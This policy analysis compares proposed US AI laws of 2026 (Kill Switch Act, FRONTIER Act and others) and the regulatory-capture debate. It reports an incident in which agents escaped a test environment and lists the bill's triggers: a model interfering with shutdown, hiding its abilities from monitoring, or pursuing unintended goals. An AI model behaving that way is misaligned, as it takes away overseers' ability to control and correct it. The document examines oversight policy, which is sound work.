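The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the July escape, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown, and the order would stay in effect during an appeal to the Secretary.

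But the Secretary could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists four kinds:

- A model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- A model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring.
- A model pursues a goal its developer did not intend.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

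The bill therefore covers loss of control much better than misuse. It would not let officials stop a model merely because tests showed it could help a terrorist.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered the OpenAI escape that preceded it. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing". The bill covers companies that sell access to a large model, so it is uncertain whether officials could shut down a model that had never had customers.

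A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations before they reached the market. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of covered models, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Remote Access Security Act is much narrower. It would extend export controls to remote use, which would help settle one of the main legal doubts about the June order. But it would not require tests, and an American could still use a dangerous model.

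Dario Amodei's November 2026 outline would apply earlier in a model's development than most of these bills. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed giving the government power over releases. In November, Amodei also proposed letting officials block risky training and imposing waiting periods before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause, arguing that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

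The table compares what officials could stop under each proposal and the evidence they would need.

| Proposal | Who could act | What they could stop | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Development, release or internal use | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary finding for a 45-day order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Operation of a model or access to it | A finding that a covered incident has occurred |
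| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Release by a developer that refuses testing | The developer's refusal to take part |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce Department | Remote use by foreigners | An export-control finding about the technology |
| Amodei's outline | Federal government | Risky training, and early use of a much stronger model in AI research | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies |

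The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a capability limit, since the draft bill would let CAISI set bounds on how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act could stop a particular training run, but only for 90 days at a time.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) proposes more gradual remedies. A new federal agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. After a serious warning, it could complete an emergency review within 72 hours. Remedies could range from a fix and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to taking the model offline for an acute threat. Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already know the model from its earlier review and only have to check one specific claim.

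CAISI couldn't do this work at its present size. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. A statute that gave it more power without more experts would leave officials depending on developers' own accounts of their models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

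Some people who want stronger regulation share Sacks's distrust of Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticises Trump for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the solution. Unlike Sacks, Karpf and Noah treat that distrust as a reason for independent regulation.

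Whether a rule protects the leading companies from competition depends on whom it covers. Audits that cost $20 million would barely affect Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by applying its licensed-verifier rules only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Waiting periods are harder to judge, because if every company must delay its next model by 60 days, the leader may keep its lead but also loses 60 days of sales and research.

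Rasser argues that the present system is already open to capture. A private report from a competitor, Amazon, led to a shutdown without any public finding or independent check. Rasser proposes reducing companies' influence on a new agency through public funding, fixed terms for its leaders and limits on staff moving between it and the industry. Those protections answer Sacks's objection better than Anthropic's promises about its motives could. A company can benefit from a rule that also makes people safer, so Congress should judge the plan by who would set the standards and whether those standards would bind Anthropic too.

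### Preparing to regulate without heavy rules

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of LawAI propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the information channels, institutions and legal powers they would need to act. They reason that AI could, within ten years, change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that nobody knows which abilities or dangers it will bring.

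Their immediate proposals would cost developers little:

- Developers would report sensitive safety information to the federal government and publish less sensitive information for everyone else.
- Independent auditors would check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether it followed the plan.
- Employees could report serious dangers without punishment, even if their company had broken no law. SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for catastrophic risks.
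- Government agencies would hire more technical experts and test more models.

Winter and Bullock argue that reporting could be a light burden, estimating that the Biden administration's proposed rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The cost to taxpayers could be much higher, but Winter and Bullock would accept almost any amount. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% chance would justify the expense.

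They also want laws that officials can update. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because it lets officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with fewer operations would fall outside the law.

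Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified event. For instance, a law could require outside supervision of a developer's hacking tests after one of its models escaped. Such rules avoid burdening every company now but, like damages for near misses, they work only if a smaller failure comes before the catastrophe.

The approach also depends on officials being willing to act. The Commerce Department would have learned more about Fable from better reports, but they wouldn't have settled how much risk to accept. Someone has to decide that either in advance or during an emergency, when there is less time and more pressure from the company and its rivals.

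Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for acting sooner. At an August discussion of escaped AI agents, LawAI's head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate, more visibility into internal deployment, and a clear government response plan before the next major incident. The FRONTIER Act contains versions of all three, so supporters of this middle course could accept much of it while rejecting Amodei's waiting periods.

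Starting early also matters because oversight takes time to set up. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, and developers up to a year to arrange their first compliance audits. Licensed verifiers could start even later, because the largest developers would have a year to hire one after the department licensed the first. If Congress waits for a disaster before passing such a law, inspectors may not start work until more than a year after the disaster.
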